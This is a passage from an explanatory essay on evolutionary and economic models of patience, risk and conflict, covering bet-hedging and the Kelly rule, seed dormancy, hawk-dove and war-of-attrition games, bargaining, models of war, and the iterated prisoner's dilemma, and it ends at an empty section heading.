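Poverty can also make patient people look impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt consider someone who gets no benefit from consumption until she has met her basic needs. Suppose she discounts at 2% a year, and a 1% rise in the amount she consumes above that minimum is always worth the same to her. If she is rich, she needs a return of only 4% to plan for her consumption to grow by 2% a year. If she consumes only 10% more than the minimum, she needs a return of 24% to plan for the same growth, because even a small saving takes a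 large part of what she has to spare.

Tannira and Bettencourt show that waiting costs and subsistence needs could produce steep discounting, but they do not estimate how much of the observed rate each explains, and they leave aggregate risk out of their model. Their work does not yet show whether the explanations together would produce as much impatience as experiments find, or more.

### Inherited patience and present conditions

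If selection fits discount rates to local conditions, populations with different histories might have inherited different rates. Robson and Robalino report that populations whose ancestors separated earlier differ more in their economic preferences today. They suggest checking whether past mortality and fertility were lower in patient countries such as Sweden than in less patient ones such as Egypt.

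In 2016, Oded Galor and Ömer Özak tested the idea that agriculture shaped how much people discount the future. A farmer who sows grain gives up food now for a harvest months later. Where crop yields are high, she gets more for waiting, so patient families should prosper and pass on their habits or their genes.

A link between ancient farming conditions and modern patience would not show whether patience was passed on through genes or culture. Parents can teach thrift, and customs can spread much faster than genes. Farming is roughly 10,000 years old, or about 400 human generations. A gene for patience that began in 1% of people would need an advantage of more than 1% per generation to reach half of them in that time. Such an advantage is possible, but it would have to last for the whole period. Neighbouring populations also share ancestors, climates and institutions, so a comparison of many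 countries contains fewer independent cases than it seems.

Differences in patience may not require separate evolutionary histories. Robson and Robalino model a population whose environment occasionally switches between two states that favour different trade-offs between present and future. Individuals who recognise the current state and adjust to it multiply faster than those who follow any fixed rule. Female red squirrels in North America similarly adjusted their breeding, giving birth 18 days earlier on average when spruce cones became more abundant. If human discount rates adjust in this way, a fall in mortality could make people more patient within a lifetime, without genetic change.

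## Does caution win when conditions are unpredictable?

Droughts and epidemics that strike everyone at once may have made people impatient, but they also put lineages that take large risks at a disadvantage. A lineage's size multiplies from one generation to the next, so one very bad season can cancel the gains from several good ones.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a bold type triples its numbers in a good season and loses four fifths of them in a bad one, and the two kinds of season are equally likely. A cautious type grows by 10% every season. The bold type has the higher average growth factor per season, 1.6 against 1.1, but a good season and a bad one together multiply its numbers by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6. Over the same two seasons, the cautious type's numbers grow by a factor of 1.21.

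About half of the seasons are good in the long run, so the bold type's numbers multiply by √0.6, or about 0.77, per season. This is the geometric mean of its growth factors, which biologists call its geometric mean fitness. If the growth factors are l₁ and l₂, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the geometric mean is

G = l₁^p₁ × l₂^p₂

A bold population of 1,000 would typically fall below one individual after 27 seasons. *Evolution in a variable environment* (Frank and Slatkin, 1990) traces the general result to a 1955 model by Dempster, in which selection favours the genotype with the highest geometric mean fitness when conditions change over time.

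The average growth factor of 1.6 per season is correct, but almost no population grows that fast over 20 seasons. The bold type's expected numbers after 20 seasons are about 12,000 times what it started with, but roughly 97% of that figure comes from the one history in 800 with at least 17 good seasons. With ten good seasons and ten bad ones, the bold type has 0.6% of its original numbers left.

Mixing bold and cautious offspring works better than complete caution. A lineage (a parent and all its descendants) that raises 32% of its offspring as bold and the rest as cautious multiplies by 1.71 in good seasons and 0.81 in bad ones. Its geometric mean is about 1.18, so it would displace the purely cautious type. Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it gives up some average growth for a higher geometric mean. Selection here favours the amount of caution that suits the conditions, just as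 it fits discount rates to an animal's circumstances.

### Shared and separate shocks

The bold type loses only because all its members have the same luck. If each individual had good and bad seasons independently, about half of a large population would do well every season, and the type would grow by about 60% a season and easily beat the cautious one. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, a paper on roundworm development, makes the same distinction. Hedging is never an advantage when individuals face unrelated risks, but when everyone faces the same risk, a gamble that could wipe out the population is never worth taking.

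In the 1970s, the geneticist John Gillespie worked out how strongly selection acts against variation caused by separate risks. This selection is inversely proportional to population size, according to *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories* (Schreiber, 2015), so it is negligible in a population of millions.

Most real risks are only partly shared, so spreading out can reduce risk as caution does. Suppose the bold type lives in two valleys with unrelated weather and divides its offspring evenly between them each season. Half of the time, one valley has a good season and the other a bad one, and the bold type's total numbers multiply by 1.6. Its geometric mean rises from 0.77 to 1.11, just above the cautious type's 1.1. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito also found in simulations that populations survive much better if their members live in different places with different histories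 (*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, 2025).

### The Kelly rule

Gamblers who reinvest their winnings have the same problem. In 1956, John Kelly asked how someone should bet if she can repeat a favourable gamble indefinitely. Tal and Tran (2020) explain in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* that if she maximised her expected wealth, she would stake everything each time and her first loss would ruin her. Kelly proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead, which is the same as maximising the geometric mean.

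If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, the Kelly rule is to bet 20% of one's wealth on heads. This gives an average return of 4% per toss and long-run growth of 2%. Betting everything gives an average return of 20%, but leaves a 99.4% chance of ruin within ten tosses. Someone who compares only average returns would see that the Kelly rule earns much less, but not that it protects against ruin.

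In 1961, Leo Breiman proved that a Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds that of anyone with an essentially different strategy by any factor you choose. She also reaches very large targets soonest on average. But in a standard approximation, she has a one-in-two chance of falling to half her starting wealth at some point. Many gamblers therefore bet less than the rule prescribes. Betting 10% on the coin instead of 20% keeps three quarters of the long-run growth and cuts the chance of such a fall to about one in eight.

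Betting less also protects against mistakes about the odds. If the coin actually lands heads 55% of the time, someone who bets 20% has no long-run growth, while someone who bets 10% grows at the fastest possible rate.

Kelly's result assumes fixed odds, whereas market prices depend on what investors do, and the survival index leaves out attitudes to risk. But average returns are a poor guide to survival in markets too. Blume and Easley discuss a model by Bradford DeLong and colleagues in which traders with mistaken beliefs earn higher expected returns because they take extra risks. They point out that higher expected returns do not show that these traders survive.

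### Seeds that wait

An annual plant in a desert can lose everything if all its seeds germinate before a drought. In 1966, the biologist Dan Cohen asked what fraction should germinate each year. In a simple version of his model, each germinated seed produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives the year with probability s. If a fraction g germinates, the plant's numbers multiply by gY + (1 − g)s in a good year and by (1 − g)s in a bad one. With a probability p of a good year, the geometric mean is highest when

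g = p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s)

Suppose half of all years are good, each germinated seed produces 10 seeds in a good year, and 80% of dormant seeds survive each year. For the best long-run growth, about 46% of seeds should germinate. The plant's numbers then multiply each year by an arithmetic average of 2.7 and a geometric average of 1.47. If every seed germinated, the arithmetic average would rise to 5, but the first bad year would end the lineage. If 90% of years were good, the best fraction to germinate would be 89%. When a good year produces very many seeds, the best fraction is close to the probability of a good year. Similarly, a Kelly bettor who must stake all her money on a horse race divides it in proportion to each horse's chance of winning.

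Cohen's model therefore predicts that plants with less reliable reproduction should keep more seeds dormant. Lawrence Venable tested this in 2007 using 21 years of records of annual plants on Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. All the species experienced the same rainfall, but some were more sensitive to it. Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* reports that the species whose success varied most from year to year had the lowest germination fractions, as predicted.

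Comparing species at one site removes differences in climate, but species that respond differently to rain probably differ in other ways that affect germination. Seeds may also stay dormant because they detect signs of a poor year, which is prediction rather than bet-hedging. *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable) separates the two explanations and uses long-term records of 12 species to model the value of germinating at different times. Prediction cannot fully explain dormancy on Tumamoc Hill, because some seeds there stay dormant even in favourable conditions. Tal and Tran also cite a 2014 study by Gremer and Venable as evidence that delayed germination in desert annuals meets the criteria for adaptive bet-hedging.

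A mixture of early and late seeds could come from genetically different plants, each suited to different conditions, or from a single genotype that varies its offspring at random. Tal and Tran note that field biologists often cannot tell which.

### Cells that survive antibiotics

Bacteria offer a cleaner case because a whole colony can descend from one cell. *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) describes lineages of genetically identical bacteria that produce both fast-growing and slow-growing cells. The slow growers are better at surviving otherwise lethal doses of antibiotics.

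Keeping a few cells dormant can protect a bacterial colony while barely slowing its growth. Suppose one cell in 10,000 is dormant and an antibiotic kills all the others. In a colony of a million, 100 cells survive, and they can restore the colony to its original size in about 13 doublings. Keeping so few cells dormant reduces growth in ordinary times by about 0.01%.

Variation among genetically identical cells does not prove hedging. Levien, Min and colleagues (2020) describe such variation as ubiquitous, and some of it is noise in how cells use their genes. A match between a population's level of dormancy and the dangers it has faced would be better evidence. Tal and Tran cite a 2005 study by Edo Kussell and colleagues which suggests that bacterial dormancy is tuned to how the environment changes.

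### When the gambler wins anyway

A bold type can lead for a long time before falling behind. In the first example, it has a 17% chance of being ahead of the cautious type after 10 seasons and a 0.6% chance after 100. When the strategies are more similar, the lead can keep switching for much longer. Tal and Tran simulated a Kelly strategy against a more cautious version of it, and in one case the lead last changed after more than 500 generations.

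They also studied contests with a deadline, in which the larger of two lineages wins. If the lineages start at random sizes and have little risk of extinction, the Kelly rule is the best strategy against a rival that also follows it, however short the contest. Against other rivals, a different strategy may have better odds. A high risk of extinction can also make a different strategy best, or leave no stable strategy.

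In a small population, the bold type may eliminate the cautious one before the first disaster. Suppose the two start with equal numbers, the bold type grows faster by 0.1 per season, and each season has a 1% chance of a disaster that kills every bold individual. In a population of 100, the cautious type is down to its last member after 46 seasons, and there is a 63% chance that no disaster has happened by then. In a population of a million, the same decline takes 138 seasons, and the chance of having had no disaster falls to 25%.

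In *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) also find that hedging can be harmful in small populations and beneficial in large ones, using models that include chance events in reproduction. This reversal occurs at realistic values for germination in a poppy and antibiotic survival in *Salmonella*. Okabe and colleagues report that it occurs at a population of about 100 when the geometric means differ by about 0.01.

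Caution is also less useful to a lineage that is already shrinking. Okabe and colleagues compared a hedger, whose numbers multiply by about 0.8 every generation, with a specialist, whose numbers multiply by 1.0 or 0.6 with equal chance. The hedger has the higher geometric mean growth rate and was more likely to survive for the first 30 generations. After 40 generations, the specialist was more likely to survive, because a run of good generations could keep it alive while the hedger declined steadily. The difference was extremely small, and the researchers needed a million simulations to detect it.

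In Stanford University's *Evolutionary theory of economic decisions*, the anthropologist James Holland Jones argues that evolution should have made very poor people especially averse to risk, since they are closest to losing everything. A herding family might keep some drought-tolerant camels even though goats are more productive. This caution makes sense if the family can get by in an ordinary year. But if it gets poorer every year whatever it does, a gamble may be its best chance.

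Selection can remove the hedging that a population needs to survive. In Libby and Ratcliff's model, each cell has one of two forms, and its offspring occasionally switch to the other. Each round has a 10% chance of a disaster that kills every cell of one form. Libby and Ratcliff first simulated populations of 1,000 cells that all had the same switching rate. Populations with a rate of at least 10% rarely died out over 100,000 rounds, while those with a rate of 2.5% or less always did.

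The result changed when both types shared a population and disasters tended to hit the same form repeatedly. Fast switchers kept producing offspring of the vulnerable form, so slow switchers replaced them. The survivors were then nearly all of one form, and a disaster that hit that form could kill the whole population. Dividing the cells into several groups with some migration between them reduced this risk.

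### Cautious aggressors

Hedging does not require a low discount rate or foresight. A Kelly bettor needs to know only the odds of the current bet, and seeds hedge without any knowledge. Hedging does not require peaceful behaviour either. *Salmonella* causes disease, and its dormant cells help it to outlast treatment. Another pathogen, *Haemophilus influenzae*, spreads its risks without waiting. Libby and Ratcliff describe how its offspring carry different surface molecules, so an immune system that recognises some of them may miss the rest.

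The same arithmetic applies to war. Suppose an attack doubles the numbers of those who take part nine times in ten and otherwise kills them all. A lineage that sends everyone grows by 80% per attack on average, but has only a 35% chance of surviving ten attacks. By the Kelly rule, it should send 80% of its members and keep the rest at home. It would then grow by about 44% per attack in the long run, far faster than a peaceful neighbour that grew by 10% over the same period.

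## When does fighting now beat waiting?

Attacks that succeed nine times in ten can make a warlike lineage grow faster than a peaceful one, but the odds get worse if the neighbours fight back. Whether aggression is an advantage therefore depends on how common it already is.

### Hawks and doves

In the hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a resource that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C, so they average (V − C)/2. Two doves average V/2, because each gets the resource half of the time and neither is hurt. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the average payoffs are:

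| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 2 |

A lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the others earn 2, so hawks spread. But when all the others are hawks, they lose 3 while a dove earns 0, so doves spread. If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 4 − 7h on average and a dove earns 2 − 2h. These are equal when 40% are hawks, and selection settles there. Every animal then averages 1.2, compared with 2 if there were no hawks.

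Leimar and McNamara (2023) note in *Game theory in biology* that only hawks remain if the prize is worth more than the loss from injury. With a prize of 12, two hawks average 1 each, while a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. Every animal therefore does better by fighting, although they would average 6 if they were all doves.

### Waiting contests

Animals often settle disputes by outlasting each other, as in the war of attrition. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) worked out how long a contestant should be willing to stay. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each animal loses 1 for every minute the contest lasts. The contest ends when one animal leaves, so the winner's loss depends only on how long its rival stayed.

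No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal waits exactly three minutes, one that is willing to wait four always wins. If every animal waits eight minutes, each spends eight minutes to win something worth five minutes of waiting on average, so one that leaves immediately does better.

The stable rule is to leave at random, with the same chance of leaving in each moment however long the contest has lasted. For a prize worth v, the probability density of waiting times is

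p(x) = (1/v)·e^(−x/v)

which has a mean of v. With a prize of 10, a rival that is still there has roughly a one-in-ten chance of leaving in the next minute. Staying for that minute therefore costs 1 and brings in about a tenth of 10, so the animal neither gains nor loses on average. One that is prepared to wait 10 minutes wins 63% of its contests, and one that is prepared to wait 30 minutes wins 95%, but each spends on average exactly what it wins.

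Maynard Smith defines v as how much better it is to win than to lose, so an expected gain of zero doesn't mean that animals competing for food use up all the energy they eat, which would seem absurd. If two birds want the same territory, v is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next-best place. An expected gain of zero means that they do no better on average than if they had gone straight to the next-best place.

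In this game, waiting longer doesn't raise an animal's expected gain, but losing less per minute does at first. Suppose a mutant with larger fat reserves loses only 0.5 a minute. If it outwaits every rival, it wins 10 each time and loses 5 on average, so its type spreads. Once every animal has the larger reserves, contests last twice as long and the expected gain is zero again. Selection can therefore increase endurance in a population without leaving its members better off.

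The model also predicts that contestants should not reveal how long they will stay, because a rival that knew it would win soon would wait. Maynard Smith cites Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, which fits this prediction fairly well. Contests varied greatly in length, and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

### Respect for ownership

Two rational contestants could avoid the wait by tossing a coin. Maynard Smith showed that animals could similarly settle a contest by any difference both can recognise, such as which arrived first. If the first to arrive (the owner) always outstays the newcomer, the newcomer does best to leave at once, even if the owner is no stronger. The reverse rule, that owners always give way, is equally stable, and whichever rule is established first persists.

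The same convention works in the hawk-dove game. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, animals that fight as owners and retreat as newcomers never injure each other. If they are owners half the time, they average 2, the same as a population of doves. Hawks cannot invade because owners fight back, so a newcomer that attacks an owner loses 3 on average.

The convention of respecting ownership can also give newcomers a reason to break it. Grafen points out in *Divisive asymmetries* that winning is worth more when ownership is respected, because the winner is likely to keep the territory for longer. If a territory is worth 1 a season and changes hands every four seasons, winning it is worth 4. If respect for ownership lets the winner keep it for 12 seasons, winning is worth 12, which is more than the loss of 10 from injury, so newcomers do better by fighting. A newcomer that finds every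 territory occupied has even more reason to attack, since it will never breed if it keeps retreating.

Leimar and McNamara conclude that territory owners do tend to win contests, but probably because they are stronger or value the territory more, rather than because of the convention. Early evidence from speckled wood butterflies seemed to support the convention. Males of this species wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In an experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, let another male move in, and then released the first. The new owner always won. In later field observations, however, the original owner usually recaptured the patch after an aerial contest. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer.

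### Fights to the death

Most animals rarely kill rivals of their own species. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought they held back for the good of the species. In 1973, Maynard Smith and George Price argued that restraint could benefit the individual if animals begin with harmless displays and fight dangerously only when a rival does so first. The idea probably came from theories of nuclear deterrence, which Price knew well. But Leimar and McNamara now think the threat of retaliation matters less than how much of its future an animal risks by fighting.

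In *The evolution of fatal fighting*, Enquist and Leimar (1990) modelled contests that end when one animal gives up or dies. They found that the outcome depends heavily on the value of the contested resource relative to the value of the future. In a simplified version, two equally strong males meet over a mate. A male that walks away can expect F offspring from later matings. If he fights to the death, he has an even chance of winning V offspring now and keeping his future matings. Otherwise he gets nothing. Fighting is worth (V + F)/2 on average, so it is better than walking away if V is greater than F. With 5 offspring at stake, a male that expects 1 later should fight, and one that expects 20 should leave. This is the hawk-dove condition again, with the loss of future offspring as the cost of injury.

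The animals that kill their rivals mostly fit this pattern. At most one of the young queens in a honeybee colony can inherit it, and they fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male *Anastatus disparis*, a parasitic wasp, live for only five to eight days in the field. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* suggests that each mating therefore makes up enough of a male's lifetime reproduction to justify risking death.

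Fig wasps allow a better test because related species differ in how violently they fight. Their wingless males mate inside the fig where they hatched, then die. According to *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, losing males in some species rarely reproduce, and males do not retreat even from stronger rivals. By contrast, male damselflies that lose a mating site can look for alternatives.

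*Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* describes a comparison of fig wasp species by West and colleagues, accounting for shared ancestry. Males were more aggressive in species with a lower density of females, where each mating opportunity is harder to replace. Aggression was no lower in species where rivals were more closely related, although biologists had expected brothers to fight each other less.

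Many of these killers also fight in places that the loser cannot leave. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* lists this as a separate reason for lethal fighting to evolve, and describes roundworms that kill each other inside the dead insect where they breed. Confinement could explain part of the pattern, but it cannot easily explain fights between male bowl and doily spiders over females' webs, which are valuable because they are hard to find. Researchers have fitted a version of the fatal-fighting model to these contests, including whether they end in death or retreat.

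Animals with a long future ahead of them are less likely to fight to the death because they have more to lose, not because of their discount rates. A male fig wasp with no later chances to mate would gain nothing from being patient.

### How patience helps in a negotiation

People can divide a prize rather than fight or wait for it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns proposing a division. A party that rejects an offer must wait to make its own, so whoever minds the delay less has the stronger position.

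Suppose A makes the first offer, and the discount factors per round are δ_A and δ_B. Let x be A's share when she proposes and y be B's share when he proposes. B accepts any offer worth at least as much to him as waiting to propose, so A offers him δ_B·y and keeps x = 1 − δ_B·y. In the same way, y = 1 − δ_A·x. Together, these give

x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A·δ_B)

If A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.90, A gets 69% of the prize when she makes the first offer and 66% when B does. If both have a discount factor of 0.90, whoever makes the first offer gets 53%. When offers follow each other quickly, the order hardly matters and the shares depend on the ratio of the discount rates. For example, a party that discounts at 1% a year gets 75% of the prize when bargaining with one that discounts at 3%.

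A and B agree on the first offer, so A, the patient one, never has to wait. Her advantage comes from B knowing that she could. If B doubted her patience, he might hold out to see whether she was bluffing, and both would lose by the delay.

Patience can therefore increase a party's wealth through bargaining as well as through saving, as long as neither side can take the prize by force. Suppose B would get 25 out of 100 by bargaining with the more patient A, but has an even chance of winning a fight that destroys 30 of the 100. Fighting is worth 35 to him on average, so he will reject any offer below that. B's strength limits what A can gain from her patience.

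### Why a longer future can lead to war

Baliga and Sjostrom begin their review of research on war with a puzzle. War destroys things, so both sides would do better if the likely loser handed over what the likely winner would have taken. Economists often explain war by saying that rivals misjudge each other's strength. McBride and Skaperdas obtain it without any such mistake, in the model where rivals must stay armed until one of them eliminates the other. If the two sides together spend E a round on arms, a war destroys D, and their discount factor is δ, they fight if

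δE/(1 − δ) > D

The left-hand side is the value today of all the later arms spending that a war would make unnecessary. It rises with δ, so fighting becomes worthwhile once δ exceeds D/(D + E). If a war destroys 30, cutting each side's arms spending from 30 a round to 5 raises this threshold from 1/3 to 3/4. If peace required no arms at all, the two sides would never fight.

A longer future gives male wasps more to lose in a lethal fight but doesn't make the mate they are fighting over more valuable. It gives these rivals both more to lose and more to gain, because the winner takes the whole prize in every later round. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) add in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that gains from war can compound if a side that does better today is also stronger tomorrow. In the earlier model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos, waste also rises when the rivals'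 resources can grow more, presumably because an early lead is then worth more.

Even so, selection may favour attackers only weakly, and their advantage may depend on how common they are. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, an attacker and a peaceful rival were equally likely to win, so peaceful players fell behind only when they met each other and settled. If payoffs determined growth, attackers would spread among peaceful players, but their advantage would shrink as peaceful pairs became rare.

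Average payoffs also don't show the chance of elimination. A lineage that risks everything in each war has only a 3% chance of surviving five wars. Being peaceful doesn't avoid this risk, because either side can start a war. At a continuation probability of 0.75, students in the experiment chose to settle about a third of the time, but only 8% of pairs had peace.

McBride and Skaperdas suggest that similar reasoning explains why the Allies did not settle for an advantageous peace with Japan in the Second World War. The Allies wanted to prevent a recovery like Germany's after the First. The model may also apply to ethnic and religious wars, whose participants often care greatly about the distant future of their group. These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, because anger and domestic politics could also make leaders refuse to settle.

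### Permanence, promises and defences

A longer future makes war more attractive only if victory lasts. Suppose each side spends 5 a round on arms, a war destroys 30, and the loser returns at full strength after missing three rounds. Victory saves both sides' arms spending for those three rounds, which is at most 30, so war is never worthwhile however patient the rivals are. If the loser never returned, war would be worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.75.

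Experiments in which players keep meeting give the opposite result to McBride and Skaperdas's. Dal Bó found in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that a longer future reduced opportunism in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment in Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden's *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (2014), players could either produce resources or fight over them. Repeated interaction considerably reduced fighting because some groups stopped altogether, often after a violent start. To reach peace, players had to make themselves vulnerable and give up the chance to take what defeated opponents owned.

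Binding promises would remove the reason for war in McBride and Skaperdas's model. If both sides could commit to disarm, each would get 50 a round, or 200 over an average of four rounds, compared with 155 from fighting. But if the promise did not bind, one side could arm in secret, defeat its defenceless rival and get 340. Threats of retaliation might make disarmament stable without a contract, at least if losers survive to retaliate. In an earlier version of their paper, McBride and Skaperdas accept that, for some range of discount factors, both this peaceful outcome and the warlike one may be possible. In that range, the rivals' patience alone would not be enough to predict whether they fight.

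The attacker's chance of winning matters too. If each side spends 30 a round on arms and peace brings an equal split, attacking in a one-round game is worthwhile only with more than a 71% chance of winning. At a discount factor of 0.75, a 30% chance is enough. Fortifications that cut the attacker's chance to 25% would therefore keep the peace between rivals with that discount factor, but not between more patient rivals with a discount factor of 0.95, who would attack at anything above 22%. If the fortifications also let each side cut its arms spending to 5 a round, the more patient rivals would attack only if their chance of winning were above 46%.

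## Does a long future make cooperation win?

In McBride and Skaperdas's war game, a longer future encouraged attacks because a defeated rival could never strike back. If rivals instead survive every encounter and meet again, one who cheats may suffer for it later. Game theorists study this case with the prisoner's dilemma.

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than nothing if the other defects. Two players who meet only once should both defect, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

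Playing a fixed number of rounds does not prevent defection if both players know the number. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. Nothing they do in the second-last round can change that, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, cooperation becomes feasible when players cannot tell how long the game will last.

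### How long the future must be

Suppose two players meet again after each round with probability w. One of them cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If the other always cooperates, he can expect a total of 3/(1 − w). If he defects, he gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if w is at least one half, which means an average of at least two rounds.

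A milder rule needs a longer future. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Someone who defects against it in every other round earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). Steady cooperation is at least as good only if w is at least two thirds, or an average of three rounds. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the research on this game, gives the general condition for tit-for-tat to resist defectors:

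w ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S)

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector.

Patience helps sustain cooperation in this game, because w must be multiplied by the players' discount factor if they also discount the future. If players meet again with a probability of 0.9, they need a discount factor of at least 0.74 per round for tit-for-tat to keep them cooperating, since 0.9 × 0.74 is about two thirds.

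However, a long future also makes many other outcomes possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 1, the amount a player can guarantee by always defecting. They can also keep defecting however long the game lasts, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds A defects while B still cooperates. A averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. If B defects, A will defect forever, which would leave B with only 1 a round. B will accept these terms only if w is above about 0.84. A long future can therefore sustain exploitation that a shorter one would not, because B has more to lose by refusing.

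The folk theorem shows which outcomes can last, but not which of them selection would produce. Researchers have investigated this by making strategies compete.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. He received 14 entries from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, and added a program that moved at random. Every program played every other for 200 rounds. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won the tournament.

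Axelrod then held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again. *The Evolution of Cooperation* notes that the entrants all knew the results of the first tournament, so they could have designed programs to beat tit-for-tat. Axelrod also simulated a population in which each program's share of a generation depended on its score in the previous one. Brembs reports that tit-for-tat outcompeted its rivals there too.

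Tit-for-tat won these tournaments without outscoring an opponent in any match, because it never defects more often than the other player. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it scores 199 and its opponent scores 204. But two tit-for-tat players score 600 each, while two defectors score 200 each.

These totals also show how cooperation can start. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 199 in each match, slightly less than the 200 they score against each other. If more than one in 397 of its opponents also plays tit-for-tat, it does better than the defectors. Axelrod's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* describes this as cooperation emerging from a small cluster of reciprocators. When games last only three rounds on average, more than a third of opponents must play tit-for-tat for it to spread, so a long future makes it much easier for cooperation to start.

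In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that reciprocity could spread in this way among organisms as simple as bacteria, and resist invasion once established. But the tournaments tested tit-for-tat only against the programs people happened to submit. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues trained programs that beat a field of over 170 opponents, including the classic ones. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found that no strategy performed well in every kind of tournament.

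### Tolerance and mistakes

Tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable either. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that the same is true of every other pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random. Brembs illustrates this with tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. It and tit-for-tat always cooperate with each other, so selection favours neither until a third type appears.

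Suppose a few players follow suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two take turns defecting, so tit-for-tat scores 500 over 200 rounds. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection, both players cooperate from then on, and it scores 597. Tit-for-two-tats can therefore spread through a population of tit-for-tat players. But once it is common, a player who defects every other round can exploit it, just as A exploited B.

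With these payoffs, Boyd and Lorberbaum's result applies whenever w is above one third. So any game long enough to sustain cooperation is also long enough for some combination of strategies to displace whichever pure strategy is common.

The result depends on players never making mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if there is always some chance of an error, a pure strategy can be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Permanent defection meets this condition, since the best response to someone who will always defect is to defect too.

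Mistakes are very damaging to tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. In a very long game, they average only 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation, even if mistakes are extremely rare, because the effects of each mistake last until the next one.

A player can avoid this by sometimes forgiving a defection. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that the best rule of this kind, generous tit-for-tat, forgives one defection in three. At that rate, someone who defects once gains 2 in that round and then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 when he returns to cooperation, so on average he breaks even. If the rule forgave more often, he would gain by defecting.

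In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, described by Brembs, 99 random strategies competed with one close to tit-for-tat. Defectors spread at first by exploiting players who forgave too easily. Once those players were rare, defectors mostly met each other and earned little, so the near-tit-for-tat strategy replaced them. A more generous strategy then replaced it.

A year later, Nowak and Sigmund let strategies also depend on a player's own last move. In over 80% of the simulations, the eventual winner was close to a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. A player who follows it repeats her last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or nothing. If one of two such players defects by mistake, she earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns nothing and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation.

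Win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators. If a player who follows it defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, she keeps defecting because she earns more that way. This helps to preserve cooperation, because it stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common enough for defectors to spread again. But the rule does badly against players who always defect, because it cooperates every second round and earns nothing in those rounds. It usually succeeds only after a stricter strategy, such as tit-for-tat, has removed them.

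In other simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, the population never settled on one strategy. Generous players replaced tit-for-tat, exploiters invaded the generous players, defectors replaced the exploiters, and tit-for-tat then displaced the defectors. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that evolution could end in either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones, and how much players remembered.

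### When cheats can leave

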